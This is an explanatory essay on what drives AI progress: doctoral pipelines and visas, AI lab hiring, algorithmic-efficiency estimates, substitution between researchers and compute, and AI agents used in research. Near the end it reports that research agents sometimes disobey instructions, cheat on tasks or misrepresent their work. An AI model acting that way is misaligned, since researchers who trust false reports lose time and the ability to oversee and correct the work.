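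Nobody has a good count of how many scientists made this move. The best official source on American PhDs is the Survey of Earned Doctorates, which more than 90% of new graduates answer, according to the National Academies' *Pathways to Doctoral Degrees in Computing* (2025). But it records graduates' plans at graduation, so Al-Hasan, who left science three years later, would have appeared as a future postdoc. The category "industry" is also broad, covering work as different as designing neural networks and setting airline prices.

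APS News (2025), published by the American Physical Society, reports on a survey in which recent physics graduates described how they use AI. One builds computer-vision models for the semiconductor industry, and another trains networks at a university to identify objects. Their answers are short, but both seem to be applying known methods to new problems.

A few physicists changed AI research. Jared Kaplan, a theoretical physicist, led OpenAI's 2020 work on scaling laws, the predecessor of the Chinchilla law. His co-author Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, also has a physics PhD. But these are famous successes, and nobody has counted the physicists who tried AI research and found nothing.

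### Where new computing PhDs go

The figures for computer science are better. The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* covers departments in the United States and Canada, with degree figures up to the 2024–25 academic year. It tracks trends using 63 departments that answered every year from 2020. Of their American graduates whose first job is known, 60.4% went into industry in 2020, 63.1% in 2022, 54.8% in 2024 and 61.4% in 2025. The share seems to have fluctuated without a lasting shift towards industry. Meanwhile, the number of computer-science doctorates in these departments rose by half, from 897 to 1,351, so companies and universities probably both hired more graduates.

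Even these shares are uncertain. The association doesn't know what happened to 578 of the 2,093 graduates from all the American departments that answered in 2025. Of the rest, 61.7% went into industry. Industry's share of all graduates could therefore be anywhere from 45%, if none of the missing graduates went there, to 72%, if all of them did.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from the university's institute for human-centred AI, uses the same survey to follow new PhDs who specialised in AI:

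| Year | To industry | To academia | Total, including government | Industry's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 76 | 72 | 154 | 49% |
| 2016 | 134 | 63 | 201 | 67% |
| 2022 | 280 | 79 | 362 | 77% |
| 2023 | 278 | 103 | 388 | 72% |
| 2024 | 288 | 145 | 442 | 65% |

From 2010 to 2022, the number of PhDs going to industry nearly quadrupled, while the number going to universities barely grew. After 2022, academia took 66 of the 80 additional PhDs. Stanford HAI concludes that these figures cast doubt on the idea of a brain drain.

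I'd hesitate to drop the idea on two years of data. Academic jobs in this survey include postdocs, who may leave for a company later, as Al-Hasan did. The AI figures also stop in 2024, and academia's share of all computing PhDs fell back from 40.1% to 33.1% the following year.

The numbers also depend heavily on what counts as an AI PhD. Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025) reports 4,854 AI-relevant doctorates in mathematics and computer science at American universities in 2022, more than ten times the narrower count of new PhDs specialising in AI. The broad group grew by only about 20% from 2014 to 2022, while the number specialising in AI grew 2.7-fold. The two counts come from different sources, but they suggest that much of the growth in AI PhDs came from students who would otherwise have specialised in something else.

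### The switch to machine learning

Published papers show the same shift: AI accounted for 21.6% of computer-science publications in 2013 and 41.8% in 2023, according to the 2025 AI Index. Some of the increase is relabelling, because researchers studying hospital records may now describe their method as machine learning when they would once have called it statistics. But much of the increase is real, because researchers in translation, speech and computer vision had to learn about neural networks once those networks beat the methods they had spent years on.

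Submissions to NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, rose from 3,240 in 2017 to 21,575 in 2025, or about 27% a year. The number of American and Canadian AI PhDs grew much more slowly, so it cannot account for most of the extra papers. China produces a growing share of them, master's students and undergraduates now write papers too, and each researcher may be writing more. Submission counts therefore overstate the growth in the number of researchers.

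This switch probably added more people to AI research than the data-science boom did, though the evidence is indirect. It also draws on a limited pool, so once 40% of a field's papers are about AI, that share can at most multiply by 2.5.

### How many people the AI companies employ

Anthropic grew from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to its filing with the American stock-market regulator, as reported in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026). Its staff therefore grew about 2.7-fold a year. *Trends in economic inputs to AI* had earlier used Epoch AI's staff data to calculate annual growth of threefold for Anthropic and 1.7-fold for OpenAI. OpenAI planned to grow from about 4,500 people to 8,000 by the end of 2026 by hiring roughly 12 a day, according to Business Chief's *Inside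 OpenAI's Plans to Keep Pace with Competitors*.

Most PhD students and researchers who move into these companies don't do research there. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) sorted the vacancies AI companies were advertising in early March 2026 by type of work. Research made up 12% of vacancies at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. Sales and related work was the largest category at both companies, at 31% for Anthropic and 28% for OpenAI, up from 17% and 18% a year earlier. Many of the new jobs are for engineers who help customers get the software working.

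Denain and Hutcheson point out that vacancies are a poor guide to existing staff. One advertisement may lead to ten hires or none. But if 12% of the people Anthropic added in those 21 months were researchers, that would be about 520 people, more than all the new AI specialists in the 2024 table. So even a company that mostly hires salespeople and engineers can take a noticeable share of the world's AI researchers.

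Comparing companies is harder than tracking one company over time. Epoch AI counts everyone at OpenAI, including lawyers and salespeople, but only the main AI division at a company like Google. The Google count may also miss AI researchers who work outside that division.

Hiring a researcher from another laboratory doesn't change the total number of researchers, but it can speed up research because the newcomer knows which ideas failed at the old laboratory. Companies try to prevent researchers from sharing such knowledge with confidentiality agreements, but California law generally doesn't let them stop a researcher from joining a competitor. Now that the leading laboratories publish less, job changes may be one of the main ways their methods spread.

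### What researchers do after they move

Companies have much more computing power than universities, so the same person may learn more in a year at a company. In *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (*Science*, 2023), Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson found that companies built 11% of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96% in 2021, when the average industry model was 29 times as large as the average academic one. Industry still built over 90% of notable models in 2025, according to United Nations University's summary of the 2026 AI Index.

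Ahmed and colleagues found that the share of papers at leading AI conferences with at least one industry author rose from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020, which still left 62% with none. Universities kept producing most of the published ideas long after they stopped building the biggest models, and the NanoGPT contestants got much of their speed-up from published ideas.

In *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021), Roman Jurowetzki and colleagues used the affiliations printed on papers to track when researchers moved from universities to companies. Researchers who worked on deep learning were more likely to move, as were those whose papers were cited more. To estimate the effect of moving, they compared the change in movers' citations with the change among researchers who stayed. Movers' influence rose at first, but the gain later faded.

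The fading has at least two possible explanations. Researchers who moved to companies may have had less freedom and done less original work, or they may have done excellent work that their employers kept secret. Citation counts can't distinguish between these explanations, and they have become an even worse measure since about 2023, when the leading laboratories began to publish much less. For example, a researcher who doubled the efficiency of a commercial model in 2026 might have no citations for it.

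Work that a laboratory keeps secret still speeds up AI research as a whole if the laboratory builds on it, even though nobody else can. A researcher who moves to industry gets more chips, but people outside the company see fewer of her results. I know of no study that has measured both effects together.

Joel Klinger, Juan Mateos-Garcia and Konstantinos Stathoulopoulos found in *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020) that the variety of topics in AI had stopped growing. They also found that companies worked on a narrower range of topics than universities did, and focused heavily on deep learning that needs a lot of data and computing power. That focus has produced very good results so far. If it stops doing so, fewer people will know about the alternatives.

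### Twice the researchers, less than twice the progress

Suppose a field has 100 promising ideas and each researcher picks one at random to test. With 100 researchers, many ideas get tested twice and others not at all, and on average the field tests about 63 of them. With twice as many researchers, it tests about 87, an increase of only 37%.

Researchers read each other's papers, which reduces the overlap in their work, but they also chase the same fashionable topics, which increases it. In December 2013 and January 2014, two groups published essentially the same method, the variational autoencoder, within a month of each other. The duplicated work still had some value, because each group explained the method differently and confirmed that it worked. Overlap is probably worse among closed laboratories, because researchers don't hear about the experiments they would otherwise avoid repeating.

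A duplicate experiment has some value even when it adds no new idea, because a result that two groups have found is safer to build on. So the 37% figure somewhat understates progress, at least in fields where people report what they find.

Growth economists allow for this overlap by raising the number of researchers to a power. In the model that Cunningham and colleagues start from, doubling the number of researchers would double the improvements made in a given year if the exponent were 1, but increase them by only about 41% if it were 0.5.

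Average ability can also fall as a field grows. If the first 1,000 researchers produce one useful idea each per year, and the next 1,000 produce 0.6 each, doubling the field raises its output by 60%. Contributions are uneven, with ten of the 38 NanoGPT contributors producing 90% of the speed-up. But the people who arrive later needn't be worse. Neural networks were unfashionable before 2012, and a brilliant student might well have avoided them. High pay and prestige may have since brought in abler people than the field had before, in which case average ability has fallen only slightly or even risen.

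#### Too many papers to read

In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (2021), Johan Chu and James Evans examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. They found that when a field published more papers each year, its most-cited papers received a larger share of citations. In electrical and electronic engineering, the top 1% of papers received 8.6% of citations when the field produced about 10,000 papers a year, and 11.9% when it produced about 50,000. New papers also became less likely to join the most-cited group.

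Chu and Evans attribute this to limited attention. Researchers who face thousands of new papers fall back on well-known ones, and reviewers find it easier to judge a paper that fits in with those. A new idea needs enough early readers to catch on, and few ideas get them when so many papers are published. On this account, extra researchers could make it harder for the field to change direction, besides each contributing less than the last.

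The evidence is about citations, which don't directly measure progress. A field might keep citing the same papers because they were right. Fields also get older as they get larger, and an old field may have settled its main questions regardless of its size. The paper shows a strong pattern, but it can't show that a smaller field would have moved faster.

AI may escape some of this because tests can show when a method works. AlexNet's test results in 2012 showed its strength without anyone having to read thousands of papers. The transformer displaced recurrent networks in language research within a few years of 2017, even though machine learning was already a crowded field. Muon went from a volunteer speed-run to use in large commercial models in under a year.

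That reply works best for ideas that quickly give a clear gain. Researchers whose idea needs several years of work before it beats the transformer still have to persuade reviewers, supervisors and funders, and reviewers are unreliable. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS gave a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees, and the second committee rejected more than half of the papers that the first had accepted. When the organisers repeated the experiment in 2021, with more than five times as many submissions overall, the second committee rejected about half of the papers that the first had accepted. So the growth in submissions hadn't made reviewing noticeably worse.

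### Money draws people in

Success in AI has raised researchers' pay. In July 2025 *The New York Times* reported that Meta had offered Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old who had recently left a PhD programme at the University of Washington, about $250 million over four years. Few people get offers like that, but shares have made many others rich. According to an IBTimes UK report on a filing, the options on Anthropic shares outstanding in June 2026 were worth $98.2 billion more than their holders would have to pay to exercise them. Divided equally among 5,300 employees, that would be about $18.5 million each. The filing doesn't show how unequally the options are divided, and the shares may fall before anyone can sell them.

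In the short run, very high pay for existing AI researchers mostly determines which companies they work for and doesn't increase their number. For the number to rise, pay and prestige have to attract newcomers, who then need several years of training.

In the association's 63 departments, applications from abroad to computing PhD programmes rose from 15,469 in 2022 to 29,071 in 2025, and applications from Americans and other residents rose from 4,444 to 6,419. Applicants often apply to several departments, so the number of applicants may have grown less than the number of applications. But the number of new computer-science PhD students fell by 15% in 2025. Across all the departments that answered, about 47,000 applications led to fewer than 6,000 offers, and about 3,100 students started.

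AI's success therefore seems to have a strong effect on the number of applicants, but there is a shortage of PhD places. Each place costs a university money because American departments usually pay their PhD students, often from a professor's research grants. In 2025 the National Science Foundation awarded about 1,500 graduate fellowships across all subjects, down from more than 2,000 the year before. The Trump administration also proposed cutting the foundation's 2026 budget by more than half. Congress rejected most of that cut, but in early 2025 departments had to decide how many students they could support for five or six years without knowing that it would.

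#### Visas

This supply depends heavily on foreign students. At least 64% of the computer-science PhD students who started in 2025 entered as non-residents, according to the association's figures. Most foreign graduates have tended to stay in the United States. Among all 2025 computing PhD graduates of American universities whose workplace is known, about 93% took a first job in the country.

American policy has made that path riskier. Stanford HAI expects the number of foreign graduates to fall in the coming years because the federal government has revoked student visas and discouraged foreign students from enrolling. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee, initially for twelve months, on new petitions for the H-1B visa, which companies and universities use to employ skilled foreigners. The immigration service later said that the fee didn't apply to people switching from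 a student visa while in the country, which spared most new PhDs from American universities but not postdocs coming from abroad.

A company that offers a researcher millions of dollars can pay the fee far more easily than a university that pays a postdoc $70,000. The rule therefore pushes foreign researchers towards the richest employers or other countries. A student who goes to Toronto or Beijing instead of Berkeley can still contribute to AI research worldwide, though she may have fewer chips to work with.

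The total number of computer-science master's students fell by 26%. The Computing Research Association lists visa and immigration problems among the likely causes, but it also notes that the large classes of 2021 and 2022 have graduated, so these problems explain only part of the fall.

### And takes away their teachers

A professor who joins a company does more research and trains fewer researchers. The median department in the association's sample awards about 0.45 doctorates a year per tenure-track professor. If nobody replaces a professor who leaves, and no colleague takes on the students she would have had, the university produces about one fewer PhD every 2.2 years, or four to five fewer over a decade.

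That calculation is close to the worst case, because departments do hire replacements and many professors keep a part-time post. The extra graduates who have gone into academia since 2022 could also help, if they stay long enough to take on students of their own. But the loss is easy to overlook because the company benefits immediately, while the missing students would not have graduated for another five or six years.

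Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin found signs of this loss in *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2024. They tracked which AI professors left North American universities for companies between 2004 and 2018, and which businesses students from those universities founded. After professors left, students started fewer AI companies and raised less money. The effect was significant for tenured professors, for those at top universities and for specialists in deep learning. They checked whether a decline in the university or city could explain both the departures and the fall in start-ups, and thought it unlikely. The best-fitting explanation was that the students had learned less about AI.

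The study measures start-ups rather than research output, and a student who doesn't found a company may join a laboratory and do well there. It still provides the best evidence that hiring professors away from universities harms the next generation. It covers a period when these departures were new and most AI knowledge came through universities. A student in 2026 can learn a great deal from free courses, open code and an AI tutor, so one professor's departure may now do less damage, although none of these can get her a place on a PhD programme.

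#### The students who would come next

The record number of doctorates in 2025 came from the large intakes of 2020 to 2022. The smaller intake of 2025 will produce fewer graduates around 2030, whatever companies are willing to pay by then. This delay makes talent a slower feedback loop than money, which a laboratory can use to rent chips within weeks.

The number of undergraduates majoring in computer science at American four-year universities also fell, by 11% between 2024 and 2025, according to Stanford HAI. Students had read that companies were hiring fewer beginners, and there is some evidence for this. HR Dive cites a Stanford study that found a 13% relative fall in employment among young workers in occupations exposed to AI, including software engineering. In an August 2026 update, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen put the gap at 19% for workers aged 22 to 25 in the most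 exposed jobs. It is hard to say how much of this AI caused, since technology companies had also overhired in 2021 and interest rates then rose.

If AI systems are taking over the routine programming that junior staff used to learn from, progress in AI is weakening one of the field's sources of researchers. Not every student put off computer science is a loss to the field, because someone who chose it for a safe salary was perhaps never going to do a PhD in it. Some students are also still studying much the same subject under a different degree title. The number of American master's graduates in subjects related to AI software rose by 17% between 2023 and 2024, while interest in general computer science was starting to decline.

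## How much each input has contributed, and whether one can replace another

Chips, software, data and staff all grew while AI systems improved, so researchers can't tell from that growth which of them mattered most. They have had more success with a simpler division, in which some of the improvement came from using more compute for training and the rest came from getting more out of each unit of compute, known as growth in algorithmic efficiency. They can't observe efficiency growth directly, so they estimate what the extra compute should have achieved by itself and count any improvement beyond that as efficiency.

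### Counting what compute doesn't explain

Suppose the models of 2020 show how test scores rise with training compute, and a score of 50 took 1,000 units. In 2023 a developer reaches 50 with only 40 units. Training has become 25 times as efficient in three years, or about 2.9 times each year. Cunningham and colleagues compare this method with how economists estimate a country's productivity growth, as the growth in output that extra workers and machines don't explain. The unexplained part also includes any estimation errors. If the developer used 80 units but disclosed only 40, the true gain is 12.5-fold.

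Anson Ho and colleagues made the best-known early estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They collected more than 200 results that language models from 2012 to 2023 had achieved on standard collections of text. They then fitted a version of the Chinchilla scaling law in which every parameter and every token becomes more useful each year:

loss = E + A / (N × gᵗ)^α + B / (D × hᵗ)^β

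N is again the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, t is the number of years since the start, and E, A, B, α and β are constants. The new terms, g and h, are the yearly gains from better methods. If g were 1.5 and h were 2, a model trained one year later would do as well as an older design with 1.5 times as many parameters and twice as many training tokens. Compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so compute efficiency would have tripled.

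Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months (95% confidence interval: 5 to 14 months). This means efficiency grew about 2.8-fold a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. Most of the gain seems to have come from newer models learning more from each token. They also estimated that 60–95% of the improvement in performance came from using more compute and 5–40% from better algorithms.

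### Why later estimates are higher

Cunningham and colleagues list two later estimates that cover everything developers do to a model. *Forecasting AI time horizon under compute slowdowns* (Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker, 2025) puts growth at 3.5-fold a year, and *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Ho, February 2026) puts it at tenfold.

The split between compute and algorithms depends on which estimate is used. Training compute for notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year. If algorithmic efficiency also triples each year, the combined effect is equivalent to a 12.3-fold annual increase in compute, and growth in compute accounts for 56% of that on a logarithmic scale.

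| Estimate | What it covers | Efficiency growth per year | Share due to compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Learning to predict text | 3× | 56% |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | All training | 3.5× | 53% |
| Ho, 2026 | All training | 10× | 38% |

These shares assume average growth rates. Ho and colleagues got a higher share for compute because they compared particular pairs of models, some of which used vastly different amounts of compute.

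The estimates of threefold and tenfold growth can both be right because they measure different things. The 2024 estimate measures only how well a model predicts text. Since then, developers have made large gains by training models on mathematics and programming tasks whose answers a program can check. This training can greatly raise a model's score in a mathematics contest while hardly changing how well it predicts an ordinary web page, so only the broader estimates include these gains.

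Some of the difference may also be error. Cunningham and colleagues warn that figures for the compute used to train models since 2024 are uncertain, because the leading companies no longer publish them. Underestimating that compute would overstate the contribution of algorithms. All these estimates also count better training data as better algorithms, and Beren Millidge thinks data explains most of the total. The disagreement matters more in longer forecasts. Over five years, training becomes 243 times as efficient if efficiency triples each year, and 100,000 times as efficient if it grows tenfold each year.

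### Gains that appear only at large scale

If better algorithms produced such gains, researchers should be able to remove the inventions from a modern network one at a time, retrain it and measure how much efficiency is lost each time, a method called ablation. Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They read Ho's 2024 results as showing that efficiency rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

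Researchers removed inventions, such as newer ways of representing word order, from small transformers and found that together they explained less than a tenfold gain. Using other papers, they estimated that the inventions they hadn't tested would add less than another tenfold. The combined gain was therefore less than 100-fold, which left a factor of more than 220 unexplained.

Researchers trained networks of several sizes to measure how the benefits of different inventions change with scale. Before the transformer, the leading design for language was a recurrent network, the LSTM. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM was modest in small networks and grew steadily as both received more compute. The researchers found that the benefits of most of the other inventions changed little with scale.

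The gain from a new design can grow with compute even if the design itself doesn't change, as a made-up example shows. Suppose that whenever the new design needs C units of compute to reach a given loss, the old one needs C raised to the power 1.2. With 10 units, the new design matches what the old one does with about 16, a 1.6-fold gain. With 1,000 units the gain is fourfold, and with a million it is 16-fold.

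Once they allowed for scale, Gundlach and colleagues could explain a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency, most of it from the switch to the transformer. Ho and colleagues had estimated that the same switch was worth less than two years of ordinary progress, using a formula that assumes an invention brings the same gain at every scale. Cunningham and colleagues summarise Gundlach's results as efficiency growth of about 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest. The higher figure is less certain because it extrapolates a trend from small experiments to models far larger than any Gundlach's team trained.

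Some of what researchers have called algorithmic progress therefore depended on chips. A laboratory that received the transformer in 2017 but continued to use little compute would have gained far less from it than Google or OpenAI did. The gain cannot be properly divided into a share for compute and a share for algorithms, because a large part of it needed both.

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the point with an extreme case in which capability equals T × min(A, T), where T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms. With T fixed at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising A further to 1,000 has no effect unless more chips increase T.

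They also offer a more hopeful explanation. Developers expected to have more compute every year, so they looked for methods that would work well at large scale and had little reason to look for others. If chips stopped improving, researchers might turn to methods that get more out of small training runs, as many university groups already do.

Progress on small models seems to have been slow partly because few people were trying to speed it up. The NanoGPT speed-run made training a small model 35 times faster on fixed hardware. The compute needed to match GPT-2, which is small by current standards, has also fallen about 2.5-fold a year since 2019, well above the 1.5-fold that Gundlach and colleagues found for small models. The comparison isn't exact, because the speed-run began with a program that lagged behind the best published methods and it measures time instead of calculations.

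### What AI researchers think mattered

Another approach is to ask AI researchers. For its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the research group AI Impacts contacted about 4,270 people who had published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 replied. Respondents received random selections of the questions, so fewer than 738 answered the ones about the causes of progress. One asked how much less AI capabilities would have advanced over the previous decade with half the researcher effort, such as 500 equally good researchers instead of 1,000.

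| Input | Imagined change | Median loss of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper computing | Costs fall 5-fold instead of 20-fold | 60% |
| Training datasets | Half the effort to enlarge and share them | 50% |
| Algorithms | Half the progress | 50% |
| Funding | Half the money | 35% |
| Researcher effort | Half the effort | 25% |

Computing comes first partly because the question about it involved a larger reduction in the input. If costs fall 5-fold instead of 20-fold, a given amount of computing is four times as expensive, whereas the questions about funding and researchers involved only halving the input. A simple power rule would mean that each doubling of the price removes the same fraction of the remaining progress. Under that assumption, the median answer implies that doubling the price of computing would have reduced progress by about 37%, almost the same reduction as from halving the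 funding.

The answer about researchers implies strong diminishing returns. If half the effort would still have produced 75% of the progress, the exponent on effort is about 0.42, and doubling the effort would have raised progress by only a third. This exponent is close to the 0.5 in the earlier illustration of overlapping research. But some of the progress came from larger training runs, so the exponent for research alone could be higher.

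These questions are hypothetical. To answer them well, a respondent would have to know what the missing researchers discovered, and whether the remaining researchers would have found it a year later. The inputs also depend on one another. Half as many researchers would have produced fewer new algorithms and datasets, and half the funding would have paid for fewer researchers and chips. Each respondent had to decide how much of these indirect effects to count.

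A larger survey a year later ranked the inputs differently. In 2022, progress in algorithms tied for second with datasets. In the 2023 survey, algorithms fell near the bottom with researcher effort, though cheaper computing stayed at the top. AI hadn't changed enough in a year to explain this. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which reports the later survey, also compared a sample of respondents with a sample of non-respondents. People working in industry were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. The survey therefore underrepresented the people most likely to know what a laboratory gains from thousands more chips.

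### Substitutes and complements

The medians in the 2022 survey add up to 220%. This total makes sense if the inputs depend on each other, but would be hard to explain if each contributed to progress separately.

Suppose a laboratory has ten researchers and ten machines, and every experiment occupies one of each for a week. It can run ten experiments a week. Hiring ten more researchers would not raise that number, because they would have no machines. The two inputs are then perfect complements. From the original ten of each, losing half the researchers or half the machines would halve the number of experiments.

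Now suppose the newcomers can do something else that is just as useful, such as proving on paper that certain ideas won't work. Each of them then replaces one machine, and the two inputs are perfect substitutes. Real research lies somewhere between these extremes. When machines are scarce, people can choose their experiments more carefully, but they still have to run some.

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which Farboodi and colleagues also use for tasks. In a common formula, research output is (½L^ρ + ½E^ρ)^(1/ρ), where L is labour, E is experimental compute and σ = 1/(1 − ρ). L and E both start at 1, and the table shows how output changes when labour grows but compute doesn't.

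| σ | Output with 10× the labour | Output with 1,000× the labour |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 5.5 | 500 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0 (perfect complements) | 1 | 1 |

The middle rows differ by a factor of about two at a tenfold increase, and by a factor of more than a hundred at a thousandfold increase. When σ is below 1, there is a ceiling however much labour is added. At a σ of 0.5, that ceiling is 2. Amdahl's law gives the same kind of ceiling for a project in which one stage never gets faster. This would have mattered little in the 2010s, because companies were buying chips and hiring people at the same time. It matters much more if one input becomes almost unlimited while the other doesn't.

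### Researchers against experimental compute

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate σ for AI research in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025). They gathered figures on staff, pay and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

Their method relies on prices. A company that spends its money well will buy more of whichever input becomes cheaper, and how much more it buys shows how easily that input can replace the other. Suppose the price of computing halves while researchers' pay stays the same. If σ is 2, the company will increase its compute per researcher fourfold. If σ is 0.5, it will increase it only 1.4-fold, because the extra chips would be of little use without more researchers to work with them.

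Whitfill and Wu estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute. They got about 2.6 when they used the raw amount of compute, which implies that the two are good substitutes. When they instead measured compute by how many experiments of the size of a leading model it could support, they got a value close to zero, which implies that the two are almost perfect complements.

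The estimates disagree because the largest training runs grew so fast. Compute for notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year, while the amount of computing a dollar buys has grown about 1.3-fold. A unit of compute therefore gets cheaper each year, but an experiment as large as the latest model gets about three times as expensive. As compute became cheaper, companies bought far more of it per researcher, as they would if the two were substitutes. But when large experiments became more expensive, companies didn't hire more researchers in place of running them, which suggests that researchers can't replace large experiments.

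Which estimate of σ is more accurate depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. The DataComp-LM tests suggest that they often can, at least when choosing training data, since small runs ranked the options much as large ones did. Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that small experiments can mislead, since a laboratory that tested the transformer only in small networks would have badly underestimated it. Laboratories usually run a series of increasingly large experiments and extend the trend, which reduces the need for the largest experiments but does not remove it. The true value of σ may well lie between the two estimates.

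Neither estimate is strong evidence by itself. Four companies provide few observations, and they all bought chips in much the same market. Staff totals include people who do no research, and pay can rise either because researchers have become more expensive or because a company has hired better ones. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

Spending is a simpler clue to how much each input adds at present. If a laboratory could get more research by moving a dollar from chips to salaries, it should do so. When no such move would help, each input's share of the budget equals its elasticity. Ben Cottier and colleagues estimated in 2024 that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training leading models, which implies that 10% more researchers would add a little over 3% to a laboratory's research effort. Managers can misjudge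 what is worth buying, in which case the budget reflects only their beliefs. The figure also applies only to the current mix of inputs. If people and compute are complements, the benefit of hiring will shrink as researchers become plentiful.

### Experiments that could settle it

Ho and Whitfill argued in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) that old data won't settle the question and that researchers should vary the inputs deliberately. Cunningham and colleagues describe a possible experiment in which a laboratory would randomly assign different amounts of labour and experimental compute to its teams, then compare their results. Random assignment would keep the best teams from ending up with most of the chips. The experiment would disrupt research, since it means withholding chips or colleagues from people who could use them. Varying the amount of work that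 AI systems do, instead of the number of people, would disrupt research less.

The cheapest way to test whether one input can replace another is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Suppose doubling both would double progress. In the formula above, doubling only one would then add 50% if the inputs were perfect substitutes, 41% if σ were 1, and 33% if σ were 0.5. An answer of 10% would mean the two inputs were strong complements.

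The differences between these answers are small, and a manager's guess could easily be off by more. The question also shares a weakness with the AI Impacts survey, though a manager who sets budgets every few months has more experience to draw on than someone imagining a different decade. Even a proper experiment would mostly measure short-run effects. A team that loses half its chips for a month may wait for results, but over three years it can learn to work with less.

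### Inputs that grew together

It is hard to tell from historical data how much each input contributed, because the inputs usually grew together. Suppose experimental compute grew fourfold every year, the number of researchers doubled, and algorithmic efficiency tripled. The tripling could be due entirely to compute, with an elasticity of 0.79, or entirely to researchers, with an elasticity of 1.58. Elasticities of 0.5 for compute and 0.58 for researchers would fit equally well. More years of the same growth wouldn't help statisticians choose between these explanations. They need data from periods or companies in which one input grew and the other didn't.

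Changes in data and software make it even harder to measure how much each input contributed. While laboratories were adding chips and staff, they also replaced older frameworks with PyTorch and unfiltered collections of web pages with filtered ones. If a model of research includes only labour and compute, its estimates of their contributions will include gains that came from better tools and data. Having more of one input also helps a laboratory get more of another, since able researchers prefer laboratories with many chips, and investors pay for chips where they see able researchers.

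Even a perfect split between compute and algorithms wouldn't separate the contribution of chips from that of people. Laboratories find better algorithms by running experiments, and OpenAI spent about 90% of its R&D computing budget on work other than final training runs. Much of the share attributed to algorithms in these calculations therefore depended on chips. Growth in compute also depended on researchers, who had to work out how to train one model on 100,000 chips.

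American export controls come closest to a natural experiment. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China, which limited one input much more than the others. DeepSeek still built a model in January 2025 that roughly matched OpenAI's best released model on mathematics tests, so its researchers evidently got a lot out of the chips they had. But DeepSeek owned many Nvidia chips, including some designed to comply with the first controls, and its researchers could study methods that others had developed with far more compute. Nobody knows how much further the same people would have got with OpenAI's chips.

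## AI systems used as research tools

A researcher at an AI company can now describe an experiment in a paragraph and leave a language model to write the code, start the training run, fix what breaks and report the result. Because the model is a product of AI research, this feedback loop is shorter than the others. Better research brings in more chips only after investors have paid for them and factories have made them, and more PhD graduates only after years of study. Developers can use a new model to help build its successor almost as soon as they have trained it. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, give this as one reason to focus particularly on software, since each round of hardware improvement takes years.

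A language model can also help with stages of a project that the other inputs barely affected. Faster chips and better frameworks did not shorten the ten hours of thinking in the illustrative 100-hour project, but a model that chose good experiments would. So far, models have taken over much more of the coding than of the thinking.

### What the models do and what people still do

Researchers mostly use language models as agents. An agent reads some files, issues a command, reads what the computer returns and chooses its next command, and it can go on like this for hours. Suppose the researcher with a new network design hands her idea to an agent:

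1. The agent finds the relevant code, writes the change and runs a short test.
2. If the loss shoots up, it looks for the bug, corrects it and tries again.
3. It trains the old and new designs several times each, trying a range of settings so that neither loses because of one poor choice.
4. It draws the charts and writes a summary.

The researcher still chose the question. She also has to decide whether the comparison was fair and whether the idea deserves a larger run.

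Chan and colleagues, who include employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, write that some research staff at the leading companies now delegate all their coding to AI agents. They also report that agents sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days. A false report can set a researcher back more than a crash, because she may plan her next month's work around it.

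Many researchers expected roughly this division of labour. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seventeen described a similar path, in which models would first speed up programming, then take over parts of projects and finally run whole research cycles. One professor said that at the last stage "the human will become the bottleneck". The sample leans towards people interested in the subject, since Field and colleagues recruited partly through papers and workshops on self-improving AI, and most of the 182 people they invited didn't take part.

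Of the 20 respondents who gave a clear answer about release, half expected companies not to release models that are good at AI research. Selling such a model helps competitors, and serving customers uses chips that the company's own researchers could use. If these respondents are right, these tools will spread less freely than PyTorch did.

### A trial that found a slowdown

In an early trial, reported in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Sida Peng and colleagues asked programmers to write a simple web server as quickly as they could. Those with GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as the user types, finished in 56% less time. But the task was small and self-contained, and the model had probably seen many similar programs in training.

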